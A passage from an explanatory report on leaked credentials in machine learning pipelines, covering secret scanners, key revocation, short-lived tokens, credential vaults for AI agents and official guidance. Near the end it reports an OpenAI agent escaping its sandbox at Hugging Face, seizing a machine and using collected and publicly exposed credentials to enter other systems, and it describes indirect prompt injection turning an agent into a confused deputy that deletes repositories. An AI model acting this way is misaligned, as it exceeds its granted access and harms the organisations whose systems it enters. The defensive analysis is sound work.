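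Google at first told Leon's company that this behaviour was intended, but reclassified the report as a bug after seeing the examples from Google's own websites. On 19 June 2026, according to Google, Gemini stopped accepting keys that weren't restricted to specific services. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* says Google also planned to reject all standard keys by September 2026, in favour of a new type tied to a service account.

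The June change protects owners of forgotten map keys, but not developers who create a key for Gemini and then publish it. More than five weeks after the change, Truffle Security's test found 31,374 working Gemini keys in public code, Linuxiac reports. The keys' median leak date was in February 2025, a year after GitHub turned on push protection by default.

### Precision and recall

A scanner can flag a harmless string or miss a real secret, so researchers report two scores:

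precision = real secrets flagged ÷ all strings flagged

recall = real secrets flagged ÷ all real secrets

GitHub advertises the precision of its scanner, but a tool that flags only the most obvious keys can have high precision and still miss most secrets.

In *Secret Breach Detection in Source Code with Large Language Models*, Rahman, Wahab and colleagues (2025) tested whether language models could remove a scanner's false alarms. They started with candidate strings that 761 search patterns had picked out of public code. A model then read each candidate with 200 characters of surrounding code and judged whether it was a real secret.

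The study's best detector was Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model fine-tuned on 24,000 labelled candidate strings. In a test on 1,500 other secrets and 1,500 harmless strings, it flagged 1,463 of the secrets, a recall of 97.5%. It also flagged 4 of the harmless strings, which gave it a precision of 99.7% (1,463 of 1,467 flagged strings were real secrets).

Secrets are much rarer in practice. Suppose 1,000 of a company's 100,000 candidates are real secrets. With the same error rates, the model would flag about 975 secrets and 264 harmless strings. Recall would still be 97.5%, but precision would fall to 79%. The model would still be useful, since about four of every five alerts would be real secrets.

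This effect is far larger for weaker detectors. GPT-4o, which the researchers gave a few examples but did not train, had 93.3% precision and 94.7% recall in the balanced test. Among the company's 100,000 candidates, only about one in eight of GPT-4o's alerts would be right. A company can also run the small model on its own computer instead of sending possible secrets to an AI provider. The model took 0.19 seconds per candidate on one high-end consumer graphics card.

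The recall figures count only secrets that the search patterns had already found, so a password that no pattern matches never reaches the model and does not count as a miss. Rahman and colleagues also treat it as a success that their model did not flag a login function with the fixed password "password", because real secrets are usually more complex, but some people do use passwords like that.

### Duplicates in the SecretBench benchmark

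Rahman and colleagues took their samples from SecretBench, which contains 97,479 hand-labelled candidate secrets from 818 public repositories. In *From Data Leak to Secret Misses*, Soltaniani and Ghafari (2026) found that most of its samples were duplicates or near-duplicates. They compared the 200 characters on each side of every candidate, leaving out the candidate itself. This surrounding code was identical to another sample's in 69.3% of the samples and nearly identical in a further 8.7%.

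If one copy of a sample is in the training set and another is in the test set, a detector can score well by memorizing the first. To measure the effect, Soltaniani and Ghafari trained four detectors on a subset of 23,352 samples in seven programming languages. They tested the detectors on the whole subset, then with only one copy of each sample, and then with only the samples that had no copy or near copy. The scores below are Matthews correlation coefficients, which take all four outcomes into account (secrets found and missed, harmless strings flagged and ignored). A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.

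| Detector | With duplicates | Exact duplicates removed | Tested on unique samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GraphCodeBERT, a language model for code, fully retrained | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.90 |
| GraphCodeBERT, with only an added classifier trained | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| LSTM, an older type of neural network | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.77 |
| Random forest, a set of decision trees | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.65 |

The random forest's recall fell from 86% to 56%, so it missed nearly half the secrets in unfamiliar code.

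Removing duplicates also left less than half the data to train on, which may explain part of the drop in the middle column. A smaller training set can't explain the last column, because the detectors in that test also trained on the duplicates and had at least as many samples as in the first test.

The same problem almost certainly affects Rahman and colleagues' results. They used about 15,000 real secrets, but SecretBench contains only 5,290 once exact duplicates are removed, so a random split would have put many copies in both the training and test sets. Their detector's scores are probably too high. The error may be modest, since the fully retrained GraphCodeBERT lost only 7% of its score. GPT-4o's results should be less affected, because the researchers did not train it on SecretBench.

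### What issuers do with a reported key

GitHub also sends keys it finds in public code to the companies that issued them. When GitHub forwards a token to npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages, npm checks whether it is valid and, if so, revokes it and emails the owner, according to npm's *Protecting package publishers*.

GitHub recommends that issuers treat every reported key as compromised, but it does not require them to revoke any, and many are reluctant to disrupt a customer. For a database that a company runs itself, there is usually no issuer to tell. Linuxiac gives the survival rates from Truffle Security's scan:

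| Type of key | Found | Still working | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| npm tokens | 101,886 | 1 | under 0.01% |
| Hugging Face tokens | 30,437 | 15 | 0.05% |
| GitHub tokens | 73,048 | 260 | 0.4% |
| MySQL connection strings | 2,421 | 1,806 | 75% |
| PostgreSQL connection strings | 12,985 | 11,465 | 88% |

Truffle Security attributes much of this difference to automatic revocation, and the difference is large enough that this is very likely right. Some tokens also expire, though, and an issuer may have retired an old type of token for everyone, or some of the strings may never have been real tokens. The database percentages may be too high if the scanner left out databases it could not reach. Even so, the Hugging Face result is encouraging. In 2023 Lasso Security found 1,681 working Hugging Face tokens in a much smaller search, though that search covered Hugging Face's own site as well as GitHub.

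Amazon takes part in GitHub's programme, but leaked AWS keys often keep working. eSecurity Planet's *Thousands of Leaked AWS Access Keys Are Still Active* (2026) reports that 768 of the 9,308 live keys in Truffle Security's AWS study were corporate credentials with full administrative control. Many of the study's keys came from places GitHub's programme does not cover, such as datasets and software packages.

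Truffle Security's *Leaked and Still Live* found that AWS keys on GitHub were about four times as likely to be revoked as those on GitLab and Bitbucket, and credited GitHub's programme for the difference. But thieves probably watch GitHub more closely than the other two sites, so some owners there may have revoked their keys because they saw an unexpected bill. When the company published canary keys on all three sites, it recorded 43 uses in the first hour on GitHub, two on GitLab, and none in 48 hours on Bitbucket.

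### What developers do after a leak

In a survey published by Krause and colleagues in 2022, 30.3% of 109 developers had encountered a leak of secrets. The sample is small, and the survey predates GitHub's default block and the spread of AI coding agents, so the figure is mainly of historical interest.

After scanning GitLab and Bitbucket in autumn 2025, Truffle Security reported about 22,000 working secrets to their owners and issuers. Six months later, 80.9% still worked. The company says 63.7% of developers had made no attempt to fix the leak. In 33% of the repositories with live secrets, developers overwrote the file, which leaves the secret in the history. They deleted the repository or made it private in 2.3% of cases and rewrote its history in 0.9%. In 5.9% of repositories, they removed a secret and later committed the same one or another. These shares add up to more than 100%, so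 some groups must overlap.

Some of the warnings may never have reached anyone, but earlier measurements suggest that warnings made little difference. Leon, in *74% of publicly leaked keys are never revoked*, followed 10,000 keys on GitHub and found that 74% still worked after 31 days, so the "never" in the title is an overstatement. Owners who did revoke a key were most likely to do so in the first three days. Help Net Security's *70% of leaked secrets remain active two years later* reports a similar share over a much longer period. The samples differ, but they suggest that an owner who has not revoked a key within a few days is unlikely to do so later.

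GitHub says that many breaches come from well-meaning developers who expose a secret on purpose. A warning may not persuade those who believe the key is harmless. Other developers lack permission to revoke the key they leaked. A security leader at a large company told Help Net Security that the company aimed to replace its secrets every year but found this hard to enforce, and that some had not changed for years. LiteLLM did not revoke its master key even though it knew it had to.

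Automatic revocation avoids these delays. Truffle Security built a workflow that scans each upload to GitHub and revokes any working GitHub token it finds. In a demonstration, the token stopped working 12 seconds after the upload, while the fastest thief in Entro Security's experiment took nine minutes. This was one demonstration with one type of token, by a company that sells a scanner. The method also works only if the issuer lets a program revoke keys, so a company would have to build its own version for database passwords, which often stay live.

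## Limiting what one leaked key can open in a machine learning pipeline

Push protection, scanners and automatic revocation all miss some keys. A company can prepare by deciding how long each key works and what it opens. The support for this approach comes mainly from threat models, design arguments and official guidance, and there has been little direct testing.

### How a key's lifetime affects the risk

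Suppose that people who would misuse a leaked key come across it at a constant average rate, r. Divide the time T for which the key keeps working after publication into n short intervals. The chance that nobody finds the key in a given interval is about 1 − rT/n, so the chance that nobody finds it in any of them is (1 − rT/n)^n. As the intervals get shorter, this approaches e^(−rT). The chance that somebody finds the key in time is therefore

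P = 1 − e^(−rT)

For illustration, suppose r is 0.1 a day, or one finder every ten days on average. A token that expires an hour after publication then has a 0.4% chance of being found before it expires. LiteLLM's master key still worked 136 days after the company published it, and at this rate somebody would almost certainly have found it by then.

The answer depends heavily on r, which nobody knows for most keys. When Entro Security deliberately leaked AWS keys, the first attempts to use them came after 17 minutes on average. The last column of this table uses the much higher rate this implies.

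| Time the key works after publication | Chance of discovery at 0.1 finders a day | Chance at one finder every 17 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 0.03% | 25% |
| 1 hour | 0.4% | 97% |
| 1 day | 10% | nearly 100% |
| 1 week | 50% | nearly 100% |
| 136 days | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

Assuming that thieves find keys at a constant rate is also a simplification. At one finder every 17 minutes, thieves would reach about 40% of keys within nine minutes, but the fastest thief Entro Security recorded took nine minutes. The rate differs between sites too, as Truffle Security's canary keys on GitHub and Bitbucket showed.

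The LiteLLM case fits the lower rate poorly. If r had been 0.1 a day, the key would have had about a one in 800,000 chance of going unnoticed for 136 days. Either far fewer people find keys in overwritten commits, or somebody found this one earlier and waited.

The table leaves out one advantage of short-lived tokens, which is that they have often expired before anyone publishes them. If a token does still work, a thief's program may use it within seconds. The harm then depends mostly on the token's scope:

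expected harm = chance of discovery × harm the key allows

A one-hour key to every customer's data can therefore be more dangerous than a permanent key to a folder of public test files.

### Five credentials at one company

The speech-recognition start-up in the earlier hypothetical case held 40,000 hours of customers' recordings, and one key opened all its storage buckets. Suppose the company now reviews five credentials: one that researchers use in notebooks, one that the build pipeline uses to test and publish code, the nightly training job's own identity, a signed link that gives a contractor the recordings to transcribe, and one for the log-reading program that support engineers use to investigate faults.

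| Credential | What it opens before the redesign | What it opens afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Notebook token | Every bucket, to read and write, with no expiry | 200 hours of volunteers' recordings, read-only, for eight hours |
| Build-pipeline token | All code and all releases, with no expiry | Test jobs cannot publish; an approved release job can publish one package for ten minutes |
| Training-job identity | Every bucket, to read and write, with no expiry | The training recordings, read-only, and one folder where it can add new models; works only from the training network, for an hour at a time |
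| Labelling contractor's link | The whole storage account, to read, write and delete, for ten years | One batch of 50 hours, read-only, for seven days; a second link accepts the finished transcripts |
| Log reader | Two years of customers' dictation | 14 days of logs, with keys and account details removed |

The contractor's new link opens 1/800 of the recordings, and the log reader can now read logs from about 2% of the period it used to cover. The notebook token no longer opens any customer's data.

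Even after the redesign, the training job needs to read all 40,000 hours, so its credential is the most valuable of the five to a thief. Restricting the credential to the training network makes a stolen copy useless elsewhere, but an intruder who takes over a machine on that network can still use it.

The company also has to check which credentials lead to others, as the storage key did through an old backup in the earlier case. An engineer can draw this as a map, with an arrow from each credential to the places it opens and from each place to the secrets stored there. If the arrows from a notebook token lead to the release system, the token needs as much protection as the release system.

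### Credentials that belong to a job

The pipeline can obtain short-lived credentials without storing any key. When a job starts, the platform that runs it issues a signed statement naming the repository, the branch and the job. The job presents it to the cloud service, which verifies the signature, checks those details against a rule the company has set, and returns a temporary credential if they match.

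The rule for which jobs can get the credential needs to be narrow. If it accepts any job in a repository, an intruder who can add a branch can start a job there and get the credential. LiteLLM's attacker extracted secrets from its pipeline this way, although those secrets were stored tokens.

After the March attack, LiteLLM's *Security Townhall Updates* set out a plan to run unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing in four isolated environments, and to publish with temporary credentials. LiteLLM later reported that it no longer used long-lived credentials to publish on PyPI. This change closed the route the March attackers had taken, but it could not stop the October attacker, who took over the release process.

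Temporary credentials also limit how much a thief can copy. An hour of uncompressed speech takes about 115 megabytes at a common quality setting, so the start-up's collection comes to 4.6 terabytes. Copying it at 100 megabytes a second would take nearly 13 hours, so a thief with a one-hour credential would get about 3,100 hours of recordings, or 8%. The storage service would have to apply that speed limit to all of the credential's connections combined, since a thief can open many at once.

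The main drawback is the engineering time required. Every service the job uses has to accept the signed statements, and the company will probably still need ordinary keys for any that do not. A training run that lasts weeks has to renew its credentials hundreds of times, and a fault in the renewal code can stop the run. If the service that issues the credentials goes down, new jobs cannot start.

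### Separate accounts and narrower permissions

The start-up could keep training data, model weights and releases in three cloud accounts with different administrators, so that a mistake in the data account's permissions would not expose the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights*, by the research organisation RAND (2024), similarly recommends limiting copies of a model's weights to a few monitored systems, and lists less secure copies as a way for thieves to get round the main defences.

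Separating accounts makes routine work slower, because the training job needs permissions to work across them and somebody has to maintain those permissions. Researchers may respond by copying the data into their own account, which undoes the separation.

Separate accounts also usually have a common owner. Experts told RAND that even in well-defended systems, a few people often have emergency or administrative access to everything, including all the encryption keys. LiteLLM's organisation owner had this kind of access. A company needs such an account for emergencies, but it should not use the account's credentials for everyday automation.

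Within each account, the safest default is read-only access. Someone with a leaked notebook token can then copy data but can't alter future training data. Researchers who need to save results can use a separate folder. The training job needs write access, so the start-up lets it add new models but not overwrite old ones. LiteLLM made a similar change to its Docker images, so nobody can replace the software behind an existing version label. An intruder with publishing rights can still add a malicious new version, as happened in October.

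For data that some programs must be able to change, the company can at least make changes visible. *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with five other agencies in the United States, Australia, New Zealand and Britain, recommends computing a cryptographic hash of each dataset, a short code that changes if anyone alters the data. It also recommends having each person who revises the data sign the new version, and recording changes in a log that allows additions but no edits. At the start-up, a job could compare the transcripts with their recorded hashes before each night's training. This works only if the credential that can change the transcripts cannot also change the recorded hashes.

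Model hubs need similar limits, because one write token can cover every model an organisation owns. Hugging Face now offers fine-grained tokens, which the owner can restrict to chosen repositories and actions. The start-up would give its release job a token that can write to one model, and its test programs a read-only token. It would then have more tokens to manage, and a thief who steals the release token could still replace that model.

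### Keeping keys away from an AI agent

An AI agent needs access to other services, but the keys don't have to pass through its model. If a user pastes a key into the conversation, copies may end up in the chat history, logs, the agent's memory, code it writes and error messages. A company can instead keep the key in a vault. The agent's request names a connection, such as "GitHub", and the vault adds the key after the request leaves the environment where the agent's code runs.

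*API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* describes two experiments run on 27 September 2026 with a vault of this kind. The researchers work for Corvic AI, which makes the vault. They gave code in the agent's environment access to one connection at a time, first to FRED, an economic data service, and then to GitHub. Before running 16 checks, they wrote down which result would count as secure for each.

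In one check, the code held no key but successfully made a GitHub request that required a login, which showed that the vault had supplied the key. The other checks looked for ways the key might escape. The researchers found no credentials in the code's 20 environment variables, which programs commonly use to pass secrets, or in 12 places where programs often store keys. Three websites that send back whatever they receive did not return the key. A request to OpenAI failed for lack of a login, so the vault had not sent the GitHub key there either. Two internal addresses from which cloud machines can obtain credentials did not respond.

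All 16 checks gave the expected result, but the FRED connection did not work. FRED takes the key in the web address, but Corvic's settings placed it in a header, a separate part of the request. The researchers classed this as a functional fault, not a security one, so it does not lower the score. However, it weakens the first experiment, because without a successful request to FRED, the researchers could not confirm that the vault was using a working key while they searched for leaks. Only the GitHub experiment shows both that the key worked and that the code could not read it.

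The test is good evidence that this vault can hide a GitHub key from ordinary code, but it is too small to show how often the vault fails. The researchers did not try several harder cases, such as a permitted website that redirects the request elsewhere or one that an attacker has taken over. They also did not verify how the vault encrypts its keys or who at the company can read them. Because a vault holds many keys, a break-in could be worse than the loss of any single key.

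The researchers also scored eight threats before and after adding a vault, multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from one to five. These scores are their own judgements, not experimental results. The score for a key pasted into a prompt falls from 25 to 4, presumably because the researchers assume that people stop pasting keys once they have a vault. Two threats remain much higher. A connection with excessive permissions falls only from 20 to 15, because hiding a key does not change what it allows. Indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a page or file that the agent reads, falls from 25 to 12.

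An injected instruction can still make the agent delete a repository through a connection it is allowed to use, so the attacker never needs the key. Computer scientists call such an agent a confused deputy, a program that misuses its own authority on somebody else's behalf. The paper recommends checking each request with fixed rules outside the model, and asking a person to approve deletions, publications and bulk exports. Approval takes time, and people who get too many requests may stop reading them. The researchers suggest running an established prompt-injection test against an agent with a vault, which would measure a risk they have so far only estimated.

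### Canaries and logs

The start-up could also put canaries in storage, such as a decoy key in an old-looking backup or a file of invented recordings in a bucket, and raise an alarm if anyone uses the key or opens the file. RAND's five security levels include effective honeypots only from the third level up, but a small company can set up a decoy file cheaply if its storage service already logs who opens each file.

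The alarm comes after the thief has started copying, so if someone takes ten minutes to respond, a thief copying 100 megabytes a second will already have about 520 hours of the start-up's recordings. A thief who knows which files to take may never touch the decoy. Backup programs and researchers who load a whole folder will set off false alarms unless the company excludes their credentials, and an intruder who steals one of those credentials can open the decoy unnoticed.

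Deleting old logs limits what a thief can find, and it is the only one of these measures that works against an intruder with full administrative access. But under the start-up's 14-day limit, engineers cannot investigate a fault that a customer reports after three weeks, and investigators who discover an intrusion after two months will have lost much of the evidence.

*OpenAI Agent Escaped Sandbox to Compromise Hugging Face AI Repository*, an advisory from IMDA, Singapore's communications and media regulator, recommends that companies keep durable logs of every command, tool call and web request an agent makes. The advisory followed the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face, in which investigators reconstructed more than 17,000 actions from such records. But commands and requests often contain passwords, and prompts contain customers' data, so detailed logs can expose both.

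The company can meet both aims by storing actions and contents separately. The vault paper recommends removing login headers, cookies and signed links from records, while keeping the connection's name, whether the request was allowed or refused, and an identifier that links related events. The start-up could keep this trimmed record for a year and delete customers' dictated text after 14 days. It would know which program read which file, but not always what the program did with the contents.

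Removing secrets from logs is hard. In March 2026 LiteLLM reported that if a customer's safety filter returned a whole request, the software could log the request's headers, including API keys, where anyone with access to the monitoring system could read them. In August LiteLLM added credential masking to its records of failed requests, but the code could not handle a record that referred back to itself, and the records roughly doubled in size with each retry. During an outage of a customer's cache server in September, one process grew to 61 gigabytes, and the customer's systems crashed dozens of times. Masking is still worthwhile, but developers need to test it like any other change to a busy system.

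### Practising revocation

A company that has never revoked a particular key usually doesn't know what revoking it will break. In a revocation drill, engineers rotate a credential at a planned time, confirm that the service rejects the old key, and record how long the process took.

The order of these steps matters if several credentials are at risk. SOCRadar, a security company, reports that after attackers stole a powerful token for Aqua Security's Trivy scanner in February 2026, Aqua replaced its credentials, but not all at once. The attackers later used their remaining access to compromise Trivy's releases. An intruder who still has one working credential may be able to use it to read the replacements for the others. Engineers can use a drill to find out which credentials they have to revoke together.

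Drills cause some outages, because forgotten programs often depend on the old key. It is better to find these programs during a planned drill than during an attack. The contractor's link should have its own drill, to confirm that the start-up has tied it to a stored policy and can cancel it without cancelling other links.

A company can't easily practise for every combination of keys, but it can start with the credentials that open the most.

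### What official guidance covers

RAND's guidance is the most detailed, but it covers only the theft of weights from the most advanced models, leaving out training data, source code and tampering. It draws on interviews with more than 30 experts and defines five security levels. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 5 should stop most top-priority operations by the most capable states.

RAND lists keys in public GitHub repositories as one way attackers obtain credentials. Its level 1 defenses include multifactor authentication and least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access it needs. At level 2, companies keep all the keys that encrypt the weights in a key management system. At level 3, they must assume an attacker already has some unexpected access and put two independent layers of security in the way. LiteLLM's controls would not have met the level 3 standard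 in October.

The advice fits the start-up only partly. RAND assumes that weights take up terabytes, which makes unauthorised copying easier to notice. A speech model may be only a few gigabytes, and a thief could copy it in less than a minute at 100 megabytes a second. A company could also closely follow the advice on storing weights and still leave its customers' recordings in an open bucket.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the framework to the methods and know-how behind AI systems, with 44 attack routes and another five levels. It is more relevant to open repositories because much of that knowledge is in code. RAND considers this knowledge far harder to contain than weights, since it is also in documents, messages and people's heads. A short-lived token can limit how long an outsider has access to a repository, but an outsider who has read about a method will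 still know it after the token is revoked.

In 2024 RAND judged that level 5 security, which is meant to withstand much stronger attackers, was impossible to achieve at the time. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a design for specialised buildings at that level, with strictly separated systems and links that carry data in only one direction. A company that has left a permanent key in a notebook has easier problems to fix before it considers such a design.

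The NSA's joint guidance covers the data that RAND leaves out, but it is mainly about whether companies can trust that data. Its ten practices include tracking where data came from, signing changes, encryption, access control and secure deletion, but none deals specifically with leaked keys. Encryption gives limited protection against a leaked key because cloud storage normally decrypts a file for anyone whose credential allows them to read it.

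The NSA advises companies to give an AI system's output the same sensitivity classification as its input. Under that rule, the start-up has to protect transcripts and inference logs as carefully as the original recordings, even though engineers tend to treat logs as disposable.

IMDA's advisory gives the most direct advice on credentials because it responds to an intrusion that spread through them. According to IMDA, OpenAI's agent ran code on Hugging Face's dataset-processing system, took control of the underlying machine, and collected cloud credentials that let it enter other internal systems. OpenAI also disclosed that the agent had used publicly exposed credentials to enter four accounts on other services. IMDA recommends keeping as few credentials as possible on each machine, using short-lived tokens with narrow permissions, and dividing internal systems so that credentials from one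 machine give little access to others.

IMDA also tells companies to revoke and rotate tokens after every use. This makes sense if "use" means a whole job, because a training job can read storage thousands of times a night and nobody could do this by hand after each read. Short-lived credentials already do most of the per-job work automatically. The advisory is a few pages long and doesn't explain how to build any of this.

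### Whether the controls slow research

Researchers often object that such controls take time from the company's main work. If the redesign takes ten minutes a day from each of the start-up's 20 researchers, the company loses about 730 hours a year, a little less than half of one person's working time. A blocked experiment can be a much larger loss than the minutes spent requesting access, especially if rented machines stand idle.

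The experts RAND interviewed disagreed about these burdens. Some insisted that a company cannot secure its weights unless it sharply reduces the number of people with access, perhaps to a few dozen or fewer. Others called this unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. They also disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave systems that hold the weights. Some considered such limits very useful and almost no burden, while others thought them ineffective and severely disruptive.

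RAND says companies can let many people work with a model through a restricted interface without letting them copy its weights. Researchers can send inputs and study the results, but the interface has no command for downloading the weights file. This works better for researchers who test a finished model than for those who change its internal structure, and someone has to extend the interface whenever researchers need a new kind of access.

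The experts largely agreed on levels 1 and 2, which contain the basic measures against leaked keys, and disagreed mostly about the higher levels. Some of the basic measures can save time. A researcher whose notebook gets a temporary token at login doesn't have to request, store or replace a key. Narrow permissions are more likely to cause delays, because nobody can predict everything an experiment will need. A company can reduce these delays by automatically granting routine requests for a few hours at a time and reserving manual approval for customer data and releases.

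When LiteLLM relaxed its release approvals in October, it removed a check while stolen tokens were still valid. The decision was not obviously careless, because faster fixes also protect users.

Companies may choose less security than the public would want. Nevo argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that market forces alone will not solve the problem, even though AI companies have strong reasons to protect their intellectual property. The argument is plausible for leaked keys at smaller companies too. A start-up that holds recordings of its customers' voices pays for every hour its researchers lose to security measures, but if someone copies the recordings, much of the harm falls on the customers.
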